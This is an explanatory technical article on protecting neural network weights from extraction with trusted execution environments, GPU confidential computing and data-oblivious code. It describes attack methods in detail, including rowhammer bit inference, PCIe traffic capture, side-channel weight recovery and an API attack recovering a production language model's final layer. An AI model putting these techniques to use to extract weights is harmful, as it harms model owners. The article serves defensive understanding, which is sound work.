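# Trusted execution environments and data-oblivious computation as defences against neural network model extraction: protection, costs and limits

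## What are model extraction, trusted execution environments and data-oblivious computation?

Model extraction means obtaining a neural network's weights, its architecture or a working imitation of it without the owner's permission. Two defences concern the machine on which the network runs. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates so that even the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter the code and data inside. Data-oblivious computation means writing a program so that the memory locations it accesses and the order of its instructions do not depend on secret data. This removes some of the clues that a TEE leaks even when it works as designed.

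The problem arises because models often run on computers their owners do not control. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, considers owners who rent a cloud provider's machines or install a model on a customer's premises but do not want to hand it over. Ordinary encryption protects the weights on a disk or in transit, but they must be decrypted for the computation. Techniques for computing directly on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for AI at the necessary scale and speed. The decrypted weights therefore stay in some machine's memory for as long as the model is in service. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the think tank RAND, strongly recommends TEEs for models whose dangerous capabilities would make them a target for state-sponsored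 thieves.

### Weights and architecture

A network with two layers is enough to show what there is to steal. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and passes them to two hidden units, which compute

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, −x₁ + 3x₂)

An output unit then computes

y = h₁ − 2h₂

For the input (2, 1), the hidden units give 3 and 1, and the output is 1. The weights are the six multipliers 2, −1, −1, 3, 1 and −2, which the network learned in training. The rest is the architecture, which consists of two inputs, two hidden units that each use both inputs, a rule that replaces negative sums with zero, and one output unit.

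Anyone who has both the architecture and the weights can compute y for any input exactly as the owner can, so a copy of both is a copy of the model. The six weights alone are not enough, because they would also fit a network with one input, three hidden units and one output, which computes a different function. Someone who steals only the architecture has a formula with six blanks and still has to pay for the training that fills them. Real networks follow the same pattern at a larger scale. Most of the computation in each layer is multiplication by a table of weights, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models of 2025 at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters.

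### Three routes to a copy

Most published attacks require only the ability to use the model. The adversary sends it inputs, records the outputs and trains another network on the pairs. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) reviewed more than 100 papers on model stealing in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* and found that the great majority of attacks worked this way. In some cases the adversary needed only the predicted label for each input. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, describe how adversaries reduce the number of queries by using earlier outputs to choose more informative inputs. The resulting network behaves much like the original but has different weights.

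An attacker can recover the weights themselves by querying a small network. The toy network's output forms flat planes that meet in creases. One crease lies where 2x₁ = x₂, which reveals the ratio between the first hidden unit's two weights. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), such attacks have so far depended on high-precision arithmetic and on small or simple architectures.

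Reading the weights directly gives an adversary an exact copy, whatever the size of the model. The adversary may take them from storage or from memory. On an ordinary cloud server, the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) can read and write all of each virtual machine's memory, as Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer from the confidential-computing company Confidential.ai. Traffic between chips can also expose a model. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that reconstructed models by listening to the connections between processor, memory and graphics processor (GPU). An adversary can also target the decryption key instead of the running machine. In one scenario from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, somebody takes over an administrator's cloud account, edits the rule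 that governs who may use the key, and decrypts the stored weights.

The remaining route is to infer details of the model from side channels, which leak information through timing, memory accesses, power use or electromagnetic emissions. For example, a chip computing 2x₁ − x₂ first holds 2x₁ and then the full sum, and its power draw varies with the number of bits that change between the two. An adversary who knows the inputs can try different guesses for a weight, predict the power draw for each, and keep the guess that best fits the measurements. Researchers have recovered layer types, activation functions and whole architectures from physical side channels. According to Qaiss and colleagues, however, they have recovered only small numbers of weights, either from the early layers of small models or by assuming that the adversary already knew the preceding weights.

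To find out how far the method could go, they simulated an adversary with perfect, noise-free measurements. This adversary needs fewer than ten recordings to get the full key of AES, a standard cipher, but may need more than 150,000 to get the exact weights of even a simple network. Making a copy that only performs as well takes far fewer recordings. For an eight-layer network, 5,000 were enough, although 200,000 were too few for a 21-layer one. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million recordings. Exact recovery of a full model under realistic conditions remains an open problem, so this kind of attack currently threatens architectures more than weights.

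### Who can take which route

| Adversary | Position | Routes open on an unprotected machine |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Sends inputs and receives outputs | Querying |
| Another tenant | Runs programs on the same physical machine | Side channels through shared caches and GPUs; direct reading if isolation between tenants fails |
| Host operator | Controls the operating system and hypervisor, and often the building | Direct reading from memory and storage; side channels in timing and memory accesses |
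| Person with physical access | Can attach equipment to the running machine | Direct reading of traffic between chips; side channels in power and emissions |

Any of them who can become a customer can also query the model. The other tenant's position is the most fragile because it depends on sharing hardware with the victim. *CloakLM* (2026), a study of defences for model serving, notes that attacks on shared caches and leftover memory require this sharing, but not physical access. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) lists, among other channels, a similar leak that appears when a GPU alternates between several tenants' workloads.

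The host operator has far more control and can pause a virtual machine, decide which physical memory it occupies and time its operations. *Obelix* (2025), a paper on side-channel defences, reports that the operator can also interrupt the processor after each instruction run by an enclave, a type of TEE.

In a commercial cloud, the host operator and the person with physical access usually work for the same company, but TEE designs treat the two positions differently. According to Asad and colleagues, AMD's design does not rely on the company to run the hypervisor honestly, but does rely on it, as keeper of the hardware, not to attach probes to the memory or open the chip. NVIDIA's design for GPUs, as Gu and colleagues describe it, allows for adversaries who may reach the machine physically and tamper with the link between processor and GPU. It excludes only sophisticated attacks, such as opening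 the GPU's package to probe the inside. How much a model owner gains from a TEE depends heavily on whether the adversary stays within these assumptions.

### How a TEE works

AMD's SEV-SNP, which protects a whole virtual machine, is a good example because Asad and colleagues document it in detail and Intel's equivalent has the same general design.

The hardware isolates each virtual machine's memory using a table that records, for every 4-kilobyte page, which virtual machine owns the page and what address that machine uses for it. The processor checks the table whenever the virtual machine uses its private memory and whenever the hypervisor tries to write there. If the hypervisor has swapped one page for another, the check fails and the processor raises an error. A read from private memory therefore either returns what the virtual machine last wrote or fails.

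Encryption, rather than the table, stops the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's data. An engine on the processor chip encrypts data on the way out to the memory modules and decrypts them on the way back, so they are in plain form only inside the chip. Each virtual machine has its own key, which a separate security processor on the same chip generates and never releases to software. A hypervisor that reads the protected memory gets only ciphertext.

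None of this would help a model owner who could not tell a protected machine from an impostor. While the virtual machine starts up, the security processor therefore measures it, which means that it computes a fingerprint of the initial memory, page by page:

dᵢ = H(dᵢ₋₁, H(pageᵢ), addressᵢ, typeᵢ, permissionsᵢ)

Here H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short string that is practically impossible to obtain from a different input. Each value of d is computed from the one before, so changing a single byte or the loading order changes the final value. The fingerprint typically covers the firmware, the operating system's core and the start-up settings. It does not cover what the machine loads later from a disk or network, which normally includes the weights.

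Attestation lets a remote party verify the fingerprint. The virtual machine requests a report that contains the fingerprint, the firmware version and 64 bytes it supplies. The security processor signs the report with a key derived from secrets that AMD fused into the chip. The recipient checks the signature against AMD's certificates and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it has approved. It should also reject outdated firmware and any machine in debugging mode. The 64 bytes usually carry a hash of a newly generated public key, which ties the report to one encrypted connection. A valid report identifies the software but doesn't show whether it has flaws.

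The last step is to release the decryption key. In the design of Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the weights lie encrypted in storage and a key management service holds the key to them. The exchange runs as follows:

1. The program in the TEE creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private, and sends the public key to the service inside the signed attestation report.
2. The service verifies the report.
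3. It encrypts the weight key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
4. The program recovers the weight key with its private key and decrypts the weights in protected memory.

The host operator's software carries these messages but cannot decrypt the reply, because the private key never leaves the TEE. The program is a generic loader and need not be secret, so the model owner and service provider can both inspect its source code to check that it uses the weights only to run the model. The design has two weaknesses. Anyone who can change the service's rules can obtain the weights without a TEE, which is why Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn against letting the cloud provider control the service. An adversary who can forge a convincing report will also receive the key.

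### Enclaves, confidential VMs, TrustZone and GPUs

TEEs differ mainly in how much they enclose. An enclave holds part of one program. Intel introduced the best-known version, SGX, in 2015, and its first generation had only about 128 megabytes of protected memory, shared by all enclaves on a machine. Intel has since dropped SGX from its personal-computer chips but kept it on Xeon server processors. According to *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (Michaud, Ramezanian and colleagues, 2025), the main benefit of enclaves is that the owner has to trust only a small amount of code, and the main drawback is the work of adapting existing programs.

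A confidential VM protects an entire virtual machine, including its operating system. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP are the current products. Existing software runs in them with little or no change, but a flaw anywhere in the operating system can expose the weights. Arm has designed a counterpart called CCA, but no commercial hardware supported it when *RealmEye* (2026), a paper on monitoring such VMs, was published.

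ARM TrustZone is older and fits neither description. It divides a processor into a normal world, which runs the main operating system and its apps, and a secure world, which runs a small set of trusted programs. Phones and embedded devices commonly have it, so it matters for models that companies ship inside their products.

All of these protect computation on a CPU, but large models run on GPUs. GPU confidential computing, which NVIDIA introduced with its Hopper generation, extends the protected area to the GPU and requires a confidential VM. Gu and colleagues describe how the VM and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive from it the keys that protect data on the link between them. The GPU has its own identity key, burned in at manufacture, and produces its own attestation report. On the newer Blackwell generation, the hardware also encrypts the links between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking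 Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The GPU still needs the weights unencrypted in its own memory to compute with them.

### Deterministic and randomised memory encryption

Encrypted memory can reveal a good deal to someone who never decrypts it. The reason lies in how current TEEs encrypt. *CipherGuard* (2025), a paper on defending programs against this leak, gives the formula for AMD's earlier processors:

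c = E(m ⊕ T(P)) ⊕ T(P)

Here, m is the value stored at physical address P, E is encryption under the virtual machine's key, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and T(P) is a "tweak", a number that depends on the address. Because of the tweak, the same value has different ciphertexts at different addresses. But the encryption is deterministic. Nothing in the formula changes over time, so the same value at the same address always gives the same ciphertext.

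Suppose a program keeps one secret bit at a fixed address and rewrites it at every step. An observer who collects the ciphertexts A, B, B, A knows that the bit changed, stayed the same and changed back. An observer who also learns the bit's value at any one of those steps can work out the whole sequence. Weights are less exposed to this than intermediate results or cryptographic keys in use, because a program running a finished model writes the weights once and then only reads them.

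Randomised encryption uses an extra input that changes with every write, so writing the same value again produces a different ciphertext. The processor must track this input for all protected memory. The first generation of SGX did this for its small memory, but *Obelix* explains that the method does not scale to the gigabytes of a virtual machine. Later SGX versions and AMD's TEEs use deterministic encryption.

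Deterministic encryption does harm only if the adversary can access the ciphertext. Recent AMD processors can block the hypervisor from reading it, and Asad and colleagues advise owners to demand this option where the platform offers it. The block operates inside the processor, so it does not affect equipment attached to the wires between processor and memory. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, identifies deterministic encryption as a major root cause of two attacks from 2025 that used such equipment, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. On Intel's TEEs, an adversary with this equipment can extract the key that signs attestation reports and use it to forge the evidence required for release of the weight key.

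### Data-oblivious computation

Even perfect memory encryption would not hide a program's access pattern, which is the sequence of memory locations it touches. *TENNOR* (Qu, Ateniese and colleagues, 2026), a system for training networks inside a TEE, calls a computation oblivious if any two inputs of the same length produce access patterns that a realistic adversary cannot tell apart. This means that no branch, loop length or memory index may depend on a secret. For example, the toy network's rule max(0, s) can be written as the branch `if s > 0 then h = s else h = 0`. The processor then runs different instructions for positive and negative sums, which may show in the timing or in the memory pages it fetches. The branch-free version computes a number b, equal to 1 if s is positive and 0 otherwise, and then sets `h = b × s`, using the same instructions every time. To choose between any two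 results u and v, the program computes both and keeps `b × u + (1 − b) × v`. *DOVE* (2021), a system for running programs obliviously in SGX, describes the same approach with a processor instruction that selects a result without branching. Either way, the program does extra work to compute a result it discards. If the secret determines which block of memory the program needs, a general method called oblivious RAM (ORAM) can hide the choice by adding accesses and moving data around. Careful source code does not guarantee obliviousness, because a compiler may put the branch back in. *BLACKOUT* (2025), a proposal for processors that enforce the property, therefore argues that obliviousness can be defined only for the machine code that actually runs.

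## Which extraction routes does a trusted execution environment close?

A TEE that works as designed stops an attacker from reading the weights directly from storage, memory or the links between chips. The attacker can still try to extract the model by querying it, because the server has to answer queries. Following the weights through a server with a confidential VM and NVIDIA GPUs shows where each protection begins and ends.

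### From storage to host memory

The weights start as an encrypted file. On an ordinary server, whoever controls the machine can copy the decryption key from memory when the model is loaded. With a TEE, the key goes only to a machine that has passed attestation. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes how a verification service checks a machine with a GPU by comparing the GPU's signed report and the confidential VM's measurements with reference values. A GPU in developer mode, which leaves some protections off, fails the check. The check normally happens once, at startup.

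The file reaches the VM through disks and network cards that the hypervisor manages. These devices cannot access the VM's private memory, so, as Gu and colleagues explain, the data passes through a staging buffer in ordinary shared memory. The host operator can copy the file from there but gets only the encrypted version. The VM then moves the file into private memory and decrypts it.

Without a TEE, the host operating system, the hypervisor and any equipment attached to the memory bus could read the whole model, but in a confidential VM they can read only ciphertext.

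Memory encryption should also stop a much weaker adversary, who can only run a program on the same machine. *DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021) showed that, when memory is unprotected, such a program can infer bits of a victim's weights without reading the victim's memory. Memory chips store bits as electric charges arranged in rows. Accessing one row very frequently can make a few weak cells in neighbouring rows lose their charge and flip, an effect called rowhammer. Whether a weak cell flips depends on the bits directly above and below it. If a page of the victim's weights lies next to a weak cell in the adversary's own memory, the adversary can therefore infer a bit of the weights from whether that cell flips.

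The main target was ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million weights of 8 bits each. The attacker had to run an unprivileged program on the machine, know the architecture and have about 8% of the training images. After 4,000 rounds of the attack, Rakin and colleagues had recovered the top bit of about 90% of the weights. In a slower version that collected as many bits as possible, they recovered all 8 bits of between 55% and 63% of the weights.

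The top bit is the most useful one. An 8-bit weight has 256 possible values, and the top bit shows whether it is negative, which leaves 128. Each further bit, taken in order, halves the range again. Rakin and colleagues then trained a substitute network to minimise

errors on the training images + λ Σ ‖Wₗ − Mₗ‖

Here Wₗ is the substitute's weights in layer l, Mₗ is the midpoints of the ranges the stolen bits allow, and λ is the strength of the pull towards those midpoints. Weights with all 8 bits known stayed fixed.

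| Network | Attack time | Test images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-18 | – | 93.2% |
| Substitute, architecture only | – | 72.7% |
| Substitute, top bits only | 10.4 days | 88.7% |
| Substitute, all recovered bits | 17.3 days | 89.2% |

Memory encryption stops this Rowhammer attack at its first step. In a confidential VM, the bits beside the weak cell are ciphertext, and the top bit of an encrypted byte does not reveal the sign of a weight. This is an inference from how the attack works, since Rakin and colleagues tested it on a desktop processor with unencrypted memory, not on a TEE. Rowhammer might still corrupt an encrypted model, but that would not give the adversary a copy of it.

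### Across the PCIe link

The weights travel from host memory to the GPU over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its add-on devices. An unprotected server sends them unencrypted. *Hermes Attack* (2020) presents the first theft of complete models from this traffic. The adversary needed access to the link to record its packets. NVIDIA does not document their format, so the researchers had to reverse-engineer it, pick out the relevant packets and put them back in order. They tested the method on three platforms with NVIDIA GPUs, and the stolen models were as accurate as the originals.

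Such recording can be done with PCIe analysers, which are common in the industry for debugging new chips, according to the NVIDIA white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). According to *CloakLM*, an eavesdropper can work out where layers begin and what shape they have from the raw bytes alone, because serving programs place weights in large unbroken blocks and use them in a predictable order.

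With GPU confidential computing, the transfer works as follows:

1. The NVIDIA driver in the confidential VM and the GPU derive session keys from their shared secret. On an H100, the engines that copy data have 32 such keys, with separate ones for each direction.
2. The VM encrypts a portion of the weights in its private memory and puts the ciphertext into a staging buffer, which NVIDIA calls a bounce buffer.
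3. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks that nobody has altered it, decrypts it and writes the weights to a protected region of GPU memory.

An eavesdropper positioned as in *Hermes* therefore records only ciphertext. Rakin and colleagues had already pointed out that encrypting the traffic would stop the attack. Unlike the encryption that current TEEs use for host memory, the cipher, AES-GCM, is also randomised, using a counter that changes with every message. Both ends keep count, so a message that an adversary records and resends fails authentication.

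In normal operation, administrators on the host can also use the link to read and change the GPU's memory and its control registers, the small storage locations that govern how the chip behaves. Confidential mode turns on a firewall that blocks access to the protected memory and to most registers.

### What outside researchers could confirm

Outsiders cannot easily check these protections because most of NVIDIA's firmware and much of its driver software is closed-source. Gu and colleagues made the most detailed public attempt. They attached one H100 to a confidential VM on an AMD server, intercepted the messages between the software and the GPU, and examined what remained visible from the host.

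The researchers first tested the firewall by scanning the entire 16-megabyte window through which the host reaches the GPU's registers, four bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads. In normal mode, 7.94% of the positions returned a value other than zero or an error, compared with 0.02%, or 1,042 positions, in confidential mode. The firewall evidently works, but no public document explains what all of those 1,042 positions do, and the researchers asked NVIDIA to justify leaving them accessible.

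They then identified six paths on which data moves between the VM and the GPU. On five of them, they could observe the protection in some detail:

| Path | Protected | Still exposed to the host |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Contents of commands and replies | Headers and queue positions, which the host can also change |
| Memory transfers through that processor | Data | Approximate size, through timing |
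| Reports of memory faults | Contents | A pointer that moves with each new fault |
| Shared CPU–GPU address space | Nearly all commands and queues | Queue positions and completion signals of the channel that sets up the others |
| Erasure of GPU memory | Commands against alteration | The commands themselves and the completion signals |

These leaks expose how the system is operating, and some might let the host reorder or repeat commands. Gu and colleagues did not obtain weights through any of them. An operator might infer something about a model from such traces, but that is a separate problem.

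The sixth path matters most here because it carries the weights. It belongs to CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running general programs on GPUs, and the relevant parts are closed-source. The researchers saw CUDA obtain keys for the copy engines but could not follow the data any further. They rated the path's secrecy and integrity as unknown, and called their account of how weights travel along it "reasoned speculation".

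A measurement on the next GPU generation partly fills the gap. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid moved 8.25 gibibytes from a GPU to the host and counted the calls to the decryption routine. The 17,505 calls handled 8.44 gibibytes, so practically all of the data must have crossed the link encrypted. Weights travel in the other direction when a model loads, and the benchmark was not a security audit, but the result is direct evidence that bulk transfers are encrypted, as NVIDIA's documents state.

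### Are the weights encrypted in GPU memory?

Once loaded, the weights stay in the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) while the model is in service. The firewall blocks the host from accessing this memory, the GPU's computing units cannot write outside the protected region, and the copy engines encrypt any data that leaves it. Before the memory becomes visible to anyone else, a security processor on the GPU deletes the session keys and wipes the memory.

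All of these restrict access. Two papers from 2026 contradict each other on whether the GPU also encrypts the contents of HBM. *CloakLM* describes the weights on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs as plaintext behind access controls, while *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes them as always encrypted, including in GPU memory.

In its introduction to confidential computing on the Hopper H100, NVIDIA states that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) "is not encrypted" because it considers memory inside the GPU's package safe from everyday physical attack tools. The GPU's computing units work on plaintext code and data.

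HBM also appears to be unencrypted on Blackwell's datacenter models, the B200 and B300, though the evidence is less direct. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) states that the hardware encrypts host memory, the PCIe link and the links between GPUs, but not HBM. Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models on this hardware. The NVIDIA white paper describes encryption of everything that enters or leaves the GPU, but does not mention encryption of HBM.

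Release notes covering two Blackwell products provide a third piece of evidence (NVIDIA, 2025). NVIDIA states that traffic between the GPU and memory is encrypted on the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips sit outside the GPU's package, but makes no such statement about the B200. If the B200 had this feature, NVIDIA would have had good reason to advertise it, since the B200 is the more expensive product.

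The contrary claim in the benchmark paper is weak by comparison. It appears in general descriptions of the technology, and the paper's own list of encrypted boundaries includes PCIe copies, the command channel and the links between GPUs, but not HBM. The paper assumes the security guarantee and measures its overhead. It probably uses "encrypted" loosely to mean "protected".

| GPU | Its own memory in confidential mode | Links between GPUs |
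|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Not encrypted | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Not encrypted, on the best available evidence | Encrypted |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | Encrypted | None (one GPU per VM) |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Protected by an unspecified method | Protected by an unspecified method |

The last row follows the wording of NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, which says the new system "protects" memory across 72 GPUs. "Protects" could mean encryption or access control. *CloakLM* argues that encrypting HBM would slow every memory access too much, but the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts its memory traffic, so a GPU can do this at least at that card's speeds.

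The GPU's lack of memory encryption matters little against an adversary who works only through software, as long as the access controls hold. If they failed, a hypervisor that got past the page checks on host memory would still find ciphertext, whereas someone who got past the GPU's firewall would find usable weights. Someone who opened the GPU package and probed the memory inside would also find usable weights. NVIDIA's threat model excludes this physical attack, and Gu and colleagues consider it difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

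### Between GPUs

A model too large for one GPU has to be split across several. The GPUs exchange partial results many times for every token (word or piece of a word) the model produces. This traffic travels over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. Without protection, someone with equipment on the links or switches could read it. *CloakLM* also treats another tenant's GPU on the same network as a possible eavesdropper.

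Partial results are not weights, but they make weights easier to calculate. Suppose that one GPU computes the hidden units of the toy network from the previous section and a second GPU computes the output. A customer who can also read the link between them sees h₁ and h₂. The input (2, 1) gives hidden values 3 and 1 and the output 1. The input (1, 1) gives hidden values 1 and 2 and the output −3. If a and b are the unknown output weights, then

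3a + b = 1

a + 2b = −3

The only solution is a = 1 and b = −2, which are the exact weights. In a real model, each exchange follows a much larger block of computation and the numbers are rounded, so the equations are far harder to solve. But every link that an adversary can read still divides the model into smaller pieces, which are easier to reconstruct.

Hopper systems assign all eight GPUs in a server, and the four switches that connect them, to a single confidential VM. This keeps other tenants out but leaves traffic on the links unencrypted. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA chose this design for performance. Blackwell GPUs encrypt the links in hardware, but the feature reached users some time after the chips did. The release notes of August 2025 still limited a confidential VM to one B200. NVIDIA now lists support for up to eight, and Verma and Drean ran a large language model across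 eight B300s in this mode. An owner who needs several GPUs and worries about people with physical access therefore has a strong reason to prefer Blackwell.

### From host operator to customer

The main argument for TEEs is that they limit a host operator to the access a customer has. Without a TEE, the operator can read the model's architecture and every weight, which security researchers call white-box access. The TEE should leave the operator only black-box access, which means sending inputs and receiving outputs.

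The operator can observe ciphertext, the machine's outward behaviour and the answers to any queries the operator sends. The ciphertext appears in memory, in staging buffers and on the links, and if the encryption is sound, nobody without the keys can extract the weights from it. Outward behaviour includes timing, message sizes and memory accesses, which would not help the operator either if none of them depended on the weights or the architecture. If both conditions held, the operator could make only copies that an ordinary customer could also make by querying the model.

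Other customers' inputs and outputs are also encrypted, so the operator can no longer collect question-and-answer pairs from passing traffic to train an imitation of the model.

The argument holds only if the isolation has no exploitable flaw, the attestation report is genuine, and the program inside the TEE does not reveal the weights through its outward behaviour. Real machines most clearly fail to meet the last condition, since side channels exist even where the encryption is perfect.

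In *DeepSteal*, Rakin and colleagues tested whether stealing a model's weights also helps an attacker fool the original with adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to make a classifier fail. With full knowledge of ResNet-18, they could reduce its accuracy on such images to 0%. When they designed the images on a substitute built from the architecture alone, the original still classified 63% correctly. When they also used the stolen bits of the weights to build the substitute, accuracy fell to about 2%. The 63% figure doesn't apply exactly to a customer, who can query the model, because this adversary could not. But the comparison shows that keeping the weights secret also protects a model in use against adversarial examples.

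### What a customer can still extract

A TEE cannot prevent extraction by queries. It returns correct answers to every authorised user, including an adversary who pays for access. Encryption protects an answer only until it reaches the user, so the adversary can train an imitation on the answers just as if the model ran on an ordinary server.

In some cases queries also reveal actual weights of a commercial model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. In its last step, a language model multiplies an internal list of d numbers, h, by a table of weights, W, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

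z = Wh

The vocabulary usually has tens of thousands of tokens, while d may be only one or two thousand, so the lists of scores contain only d independent directions, however many lists an adversary collects. The adversary can count these directions to learn d, a detail of the architecture, and use them to recover W up to a change of coordinates.

For less than $20 in queries, the researchers recovered this entire last table for two of OpenAI's smaller models, Ada and Babbage, and found that d was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. They also determined d for GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its table would cost less than $2,000. The attack recovered only that one layer of the model. It required an interface that disclosed information about token scores, and OpenAI and Google restricted their interfaces after the researchers warned them. A TEE would not have hindered the attack,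 because the adversary used only answers that the service was meant to give.

The defences against this route are therefore limits on the service, such as how much detail an answer contains and how many queries one customer may send. A TEE can help enforce these limits when the model runs on somebody else's premises, where the operator is often also the customer and can query the model day and night. If the limits are part of the attested program, the operator cannot simply remove them, because the altered program would have a different fingerprint and would not receive the key. A query counter also needs protection, or the operator could reset it by restarting the machine.

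## What can a host operator infer about a protected model from outside?

A TEE encrypts a model's memory, but the host operator still controls the rest of the machine. The operator can watch which parts of memory the model's program uses, how long its instructions take and, on some processors, when a stored value changes. Researchers have used such side channels to recover nearly complete architectures of small models, some exact weights, and substitute weights that do the same job. Their targets were far smaller and simpler than a large language model on a protected GPU.

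### Why isolation leaves traces

The host schedules a confidential VM, manages its memory, and shares caches and memory controllers with it. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026), a study of Intel TDX, explains that the VM's activity shows up in these shared parts even though the host cannot read the VM's memory. An SGX enclave depends on the host even more closely, because the host's operating system handles its page faults, the interruptions that occur when a program touches a page of memory that is not currently available.

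Such traces matter only if they depend on something secret. Most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication, which normally uses every weight in a fixed order, whatever its value. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *HyperTheft* that researchers had therefore believed a TEE kept the weights safe from the usual side channels.

Some programs, however, save time by skipping multiplications by zero, and *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* describes an attack that used the resulting differences in running time to predict a network's outputs. Activation functions, which transform each neuron's sum, may also run different instructions for different numbers.

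The architecture is more exposed than the weights, because it determines which functions the program calls and how often each loop repeats. A host operator can therefore infer the whole architecture without learning any of the weights.

### One neuron and one branch

A neuron with one input x is enough to show how a path through a program can reveal a weight. It has a weight w and a bias b, a constant that networks also learn and that the earlier toy network left out:

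y = max(0, wx + b)

This is the toy network's activation function, known as ReLU. Suppose the program tests whether the sum is negative and, if it is, takes a separate branch that returns zero. The host operator cannot read the sum but can see which branch the program took. An operator who can also submit inputs can vary x until the branch changes. Call that input x*. The sum there is zero, so

wx* + b = 0

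b/w = −x*

If the branch changes at x* = 1.5, the ratio of bias to weight is −1.5. Both w = 2, b = −3 and w = 4, b = −6 fit this ratio. The operator also learns the sign of w, because the neuron returns zero below 1.5 if w is positive and above 1.5 if w is negative.

The operator knows w and b except for their scale, which a copy does not need. Doubling both w and b doubles the neuron's output, and the copy can offset this by halving the next layer's weight on that neuron. The operator still has to find the next layer's weights.

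An ordinary customer can search for the point where a neuron switches branches by looking for an abrupt change in the slope of the model's outputs, but needs outputs detailed enough to show it. The operator sees which branch each neuron takes, even if the model returns only a label.

The compiler determines whether the branch exists. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) examined ReLU in a version of the TensorFlow library for very small devices. With optimisation turned off, the compiled program contained a conditional jump, and the operator could tell positive from negative sums by a difference of as little as one instruction. With the default settings, the compiler produced branch-free code that removed the leak, although nobody had designed it to do so for security.

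Activation functions that use the exponential function reveal more, because its usual implementations contain several branches. The version supplied with SGX exits early if its input is above about 88.72, where the result is too large to store, or below about −103.97, where it is too small. Suppose a neuron applies this function to wx + b, and the early exits begin at x = 45.86 and x = −50.485. Then

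45.86w + b = 88.72

−50.485w + b = −103.97

The only solution is w = 2 and b = −3, so this time the operator learns the exact values, including the scale.

### Page accesses and instruction counts

To see such branches, an operator needs a record of what the program does. The host can build one by making a page of the enclave's memory temporarily unavailable and waiting for the fault that occurs when the enclave next needs it. The fault reveals which page the enclave accessed but not the position within it, and a typical 4-kilobyte page can hold many functions. A loop that stays within one code page and one data page appears in the record only once, however many times it repeats.

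The operator can get a much finer record by interrupting the enclave after every instruction. Combined with tracking of page accesses, this shows how many instructions the enclave executes on each page before it moves to another. Two functions on the same page usually differ in length, so the operator can tell them apart by their instruction counts.

Spielman and colleagues used this record to extract weights from a network that predicts insurance costs from 11 inputs. The network ran in an SGX enclave, and its first layer had 100 neurons with an exponential activation function. Their adversary controlled the operating system, knew the program and the architecture, and could submit any numbers as inputs, but did not need to see the outputs.

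The attack recovered all 1,200 parameters of the first layer, made up of 1,100 weights and 100 biases. The number of times the network has to run is

Q = P × N × S

where P is the number of unknowns per neuron, N is the number of neurons and S is the number of steps in each search for a threshold. With 12 unknowns, 100 neurons and 20 steps, this comes to 24,000 runs, plus a smaller number for calibration. At that point the average error was below 1%. Longer searches brought it down to about 0.04%, although the worst parameter was still about 15% off.

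Deeper layers were much harder to recover. Spielman and colleagues also attacked a small network that used sigmoid, a more common activation function, and again recovered the first layer. For one neuron in the second layer, they collected 35 equations with five unknowns but could not solve them because they did not know the signs of the sums.

An adversary cannot freely choose the inputs of a deeper layer, because they are the outputs of the layer before it. Sigmoid returns only values between 0 and 1, which are often too small to push the next neuron past a threshold. Some networks may therefore resist this method beyond the first layer, depending on their weights and architecture.

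The same study surveyed activation functions in widely used libraries. In PyTorch, ReLU did not leak but sigmoid did, because PyTorch used the operating system's standard mathematics library for part of the computation. PyTorch's softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, was safe only if the processor supported certain vector instructions. An enclave normally has to rely on the host to report which instructions are available, so a dishonest host could make the program use the leaky version.

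### Cache accesses

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data, typically in lines of 64 bytes. A 4-kilobyte page contains 64 such lines, so an operator who can observe individual lines can locate memory accesses much more precisely than page faults allow.

*DNN Latency Sequencing* (Park, Kong and colleagues, 2026) lists four earlier attacks that worked out a network's architecture from its cache use, two of them by inferring the dimensions of its matrices. None was designed for a TEE, and some of their techniques fail there. For example, one technique requires the adversary and the victim to share memory pages, which SGX forbids.

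Intel built TDX with more protection against side channels than SGX has. The host cannot edit the tables that control a protected VM's private memory, and a countermeasure makes it harder to interrupt the VM after each instruction. If the host tries to read private memory, it receives a fixed pattern instead of ciphertext.

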